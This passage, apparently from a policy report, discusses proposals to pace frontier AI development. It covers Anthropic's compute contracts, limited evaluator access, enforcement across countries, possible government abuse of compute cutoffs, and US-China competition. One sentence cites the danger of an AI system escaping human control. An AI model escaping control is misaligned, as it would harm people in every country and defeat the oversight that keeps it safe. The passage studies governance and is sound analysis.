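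A cap would also conflict with existing contracts. Anthropic has committed about $437 billion to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, nearly all of it without a right to terminate for convenience. If a treaty banned large training runs, Anthropic could use those chips only for inference and smaller jobs, and it might not earn enough from them to cover the rent. Governments would have to decide whether the cap excused Anthropic from paying, and if it did, lenders and providers would bear the loss.

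### Enforcement, abuse and competition between countries

Evaluators' employee-like access may be weaker than it sounds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, but that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If a developer can decide what evaluators publish, its competitors have less reason to trust that it has slowed down.

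Heim and colleagues argue that rules on providers would work only if many countries adopted them, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. A developer that rents can move without building anything, provided it can find an available cluster.

The Pentagon dispute shows how a government might misuse control over providers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned in October that the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Cutting off compute would be a harsher punishment than a procurement ban, which takes away some of a developer's customers. If all of Anthropic's providers disconnected it, Claude would stop working for everyone. Judge Lin took 27 days to block the February order, and a developer without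 compute for that long could lose many customers before it won in court. A law that allowed compute suspensions would therefore need very fast court review.

Some critics also object to letting the leading companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A common limit can protect the leader, particularly if newcomers have to meet it before they have any revenue. Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

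Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Diario TI reports his estimate that American labs are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a six-week delay would use up little of the lead, but a year's pause by American companies alone could use up all of it. Tighter controls on chips and remote access might slow Chinese developers too, which is one reason Amodei wants such controls alongside any domestic limits.

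An agreement among democracies would not address some of the dangers. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a biological weapon designed with AI, or a system that escapes human control, would threaten countries inside and outside the coalition. A treaty that included the United States and China would address this, but neither government responded warmly to the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.
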